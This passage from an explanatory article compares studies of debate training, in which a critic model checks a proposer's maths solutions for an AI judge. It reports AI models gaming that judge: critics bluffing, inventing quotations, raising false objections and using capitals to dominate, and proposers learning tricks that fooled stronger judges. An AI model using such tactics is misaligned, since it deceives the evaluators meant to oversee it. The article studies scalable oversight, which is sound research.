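When the proposer trained with a critic, it did not develop the same tricks, though it still took shortcuts. The critic learned to point out real gaps in solutions and to quibble over the wording of problems. In one transcript, the proposer had minimized an expression at a value that no permitted numbers could produce. The critic explained this in fewer than 100 words, and the judge rejected the solution. In another, the critic raised a false objection to a correct solution about logarithms, and the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

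Rewards mattered more than instructions. In most runs, the researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but later it almost never did, because it got more reward when the judge rejected a solution. The same effect helped when the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers and deceive the judge. During training, the proposer learned to ignore this instruction and solve the problems, apparently because that was an easier way to win. The researchers call this a mild test, since an instruction in a prompt is much easier to override than a habit learned in training.

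### Why the critic needed a word limit

All these debate results depend on limiting each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with every extra word. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques became much longer and the critic won almost every debate. The team's blog post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, reports that the proposer's accuracy collapsed in these runs. Even in the successful runs, the critic used bold type and capital letters and told the judge that the solution had a catastrophic flaw.

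The critic has an advantage because it reads the solution before writing, while the proposer has to prepare for every possible objection. The judge also tended to favor longer text, and the length limit made this bias harder to exploit. Limits on length and speed also removed the AI's advantage in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments.

A word limit can cut necessary explanation as well as padding. The objection to the minimized expression fitted easily into 100 words, but explaining an error that depends on several earlier results might take 500. If the critic can't make the judge understand such errors, training may leave them in the proposer's solutions. The researchers tested limits only up to 150 words. At that length, the critic was already more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debates, although the proposer's accuracy stayed stable.

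Adding another short turn could help more than allowing longer turns. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its evaluation to fewer than 50 words. The judge's reliability then declined quickly without a critic, more slowly with one, and most slowly when the proposer could also reply. With the reply, the proposer was nearly as accurate as it had been in ordinary debates with the stronger judge. The judge reached better verdicts even though neither side argued honestly. The critic often bluffed and invented quotations from the solution, and the proposer answered with capital letters and accusations.

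Another experiment suggests that getting the judge to recognize errors is harder than finding them. The researchers trained only the critic, this time using correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge may have been too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too noisy for the critic to learn what worked.

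### Why the three studies disagree

| Study | How it optimized the debaters | Effect on the proposer's accuracy | Effect on the judge's verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wells and colleagues | Reinforcement learning for both | Rose, and rose further than without a critic when the judge was weak | Rejected more and more correct solutions |
| Arcadia Alignment | Best-of-n selection, for one side or both | Higher with a critic than without; no measurable gain from optimizing the critic | Less judge hacking on programs and proofs |
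| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | Reinforcement learning for both, with a word limit | Higher peak that lasted longer | Stayed reliable for much longer |

All three studies found that a critic can improve the proposer's answers. Their results differ on what happens to the judge, which the Google DeepMind researchers attribute partly to the difficulty of the problems. Wells and colleagues started with a model that could already solve most of their problems, so they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. A critic that mostly sees correct solutions can rarely win honestly, so it has more incentive to learn spurious objections. Wells and colleagues also set no comparably tight limit on critiques. The critic had the last word in both their experiment and Google DeepMind's main one, so that can't fully explain the difference.

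The studies also differ on whether the critic needs training. In Arcadia Alignment's tests, an ordinary critic did as well as a carefully selected one. In Google DeepMind's preliminary runs, a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic. Neither finding is firm enough to settle the question. One possible explanation for the difference is that best-of-n selection only compares solutions to the same question, so the proposer can't reuse a trick from one question on the next, whereas reinforcement learning gives it many chances to discover what a fixed critic misses. Even then, a fixed critic may make a weak judge harder to exploit.

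The Google DeepMind researchers tried two simpler changes that might have made a critic unnecessary, but neither helped. When the judge was shown two solutions to compare, the proposer learned to exploit it even faster. Asking the proposer to write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, which then fell faster than it did without the steps.

### From mathematics to questions nobody can check

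None of the three debate-training studies tested human judges, but AI judges are realistic in one respect, because training needs more verdicts than people can supply. Liu and colleagues' longest runs scored at least 1.2 million replies, which would take people more than 61,000 hours at three minutes each. Even if human judgment guided the training, debaters would therefore mostly learn to win over a model that imitates that judgment.

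The AI judge may make both human errors and errors of its own. Few people would accept a solution because it contained an imaginary judge's approval, but many might accept one with a smooth explanation and a hidden mistake, as evaluators did in Wen and colleagues' experiment after the model was trained with RLHF. Keeping the AI judge's verdicts reliable doesn't protect against the second kind of answer if the judge has learned to make the same mistake as people. To test for this, people would have to judge the proposer's solutions before and after debate training, as contractors did for the solutions in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment.

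Mathematics also suits critics, because a critic can often point to a step that doesn't follow. The Google DeepMind researchers expect judges to find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones on questions that depend on values or uncertain evidence. But their mathematics task was unusually hard in another way. The judge had to rule only on whether the final answer was correct, so finding a flawed step didn't settle the verdict, and the judge might have had to solve the problem itself. A critic could be more useful on a task where the reasoning itself has to be sound.

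The larger difficulty is knowing whether debate training has worked. The researchers had an answer key, so they could see that accuracy collapsed without word limits and adjust the game. For a question without an answer key, such as which flood defences a city should build, reward might rise in the same way whether the proposer was improving or the proposer and critic were both learning to exploit the judge.

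The team suggests replacing the answer key with a more powerful AI judge that is kept out of training. Liu and colleagues' results show how this could fail. A model trained against a weak judge learned a trick, and two much stronger judges gave that trick high marks. The researchers discovered the trick only when they read the answers themselves, which was enough because it was obvious to a human reader.
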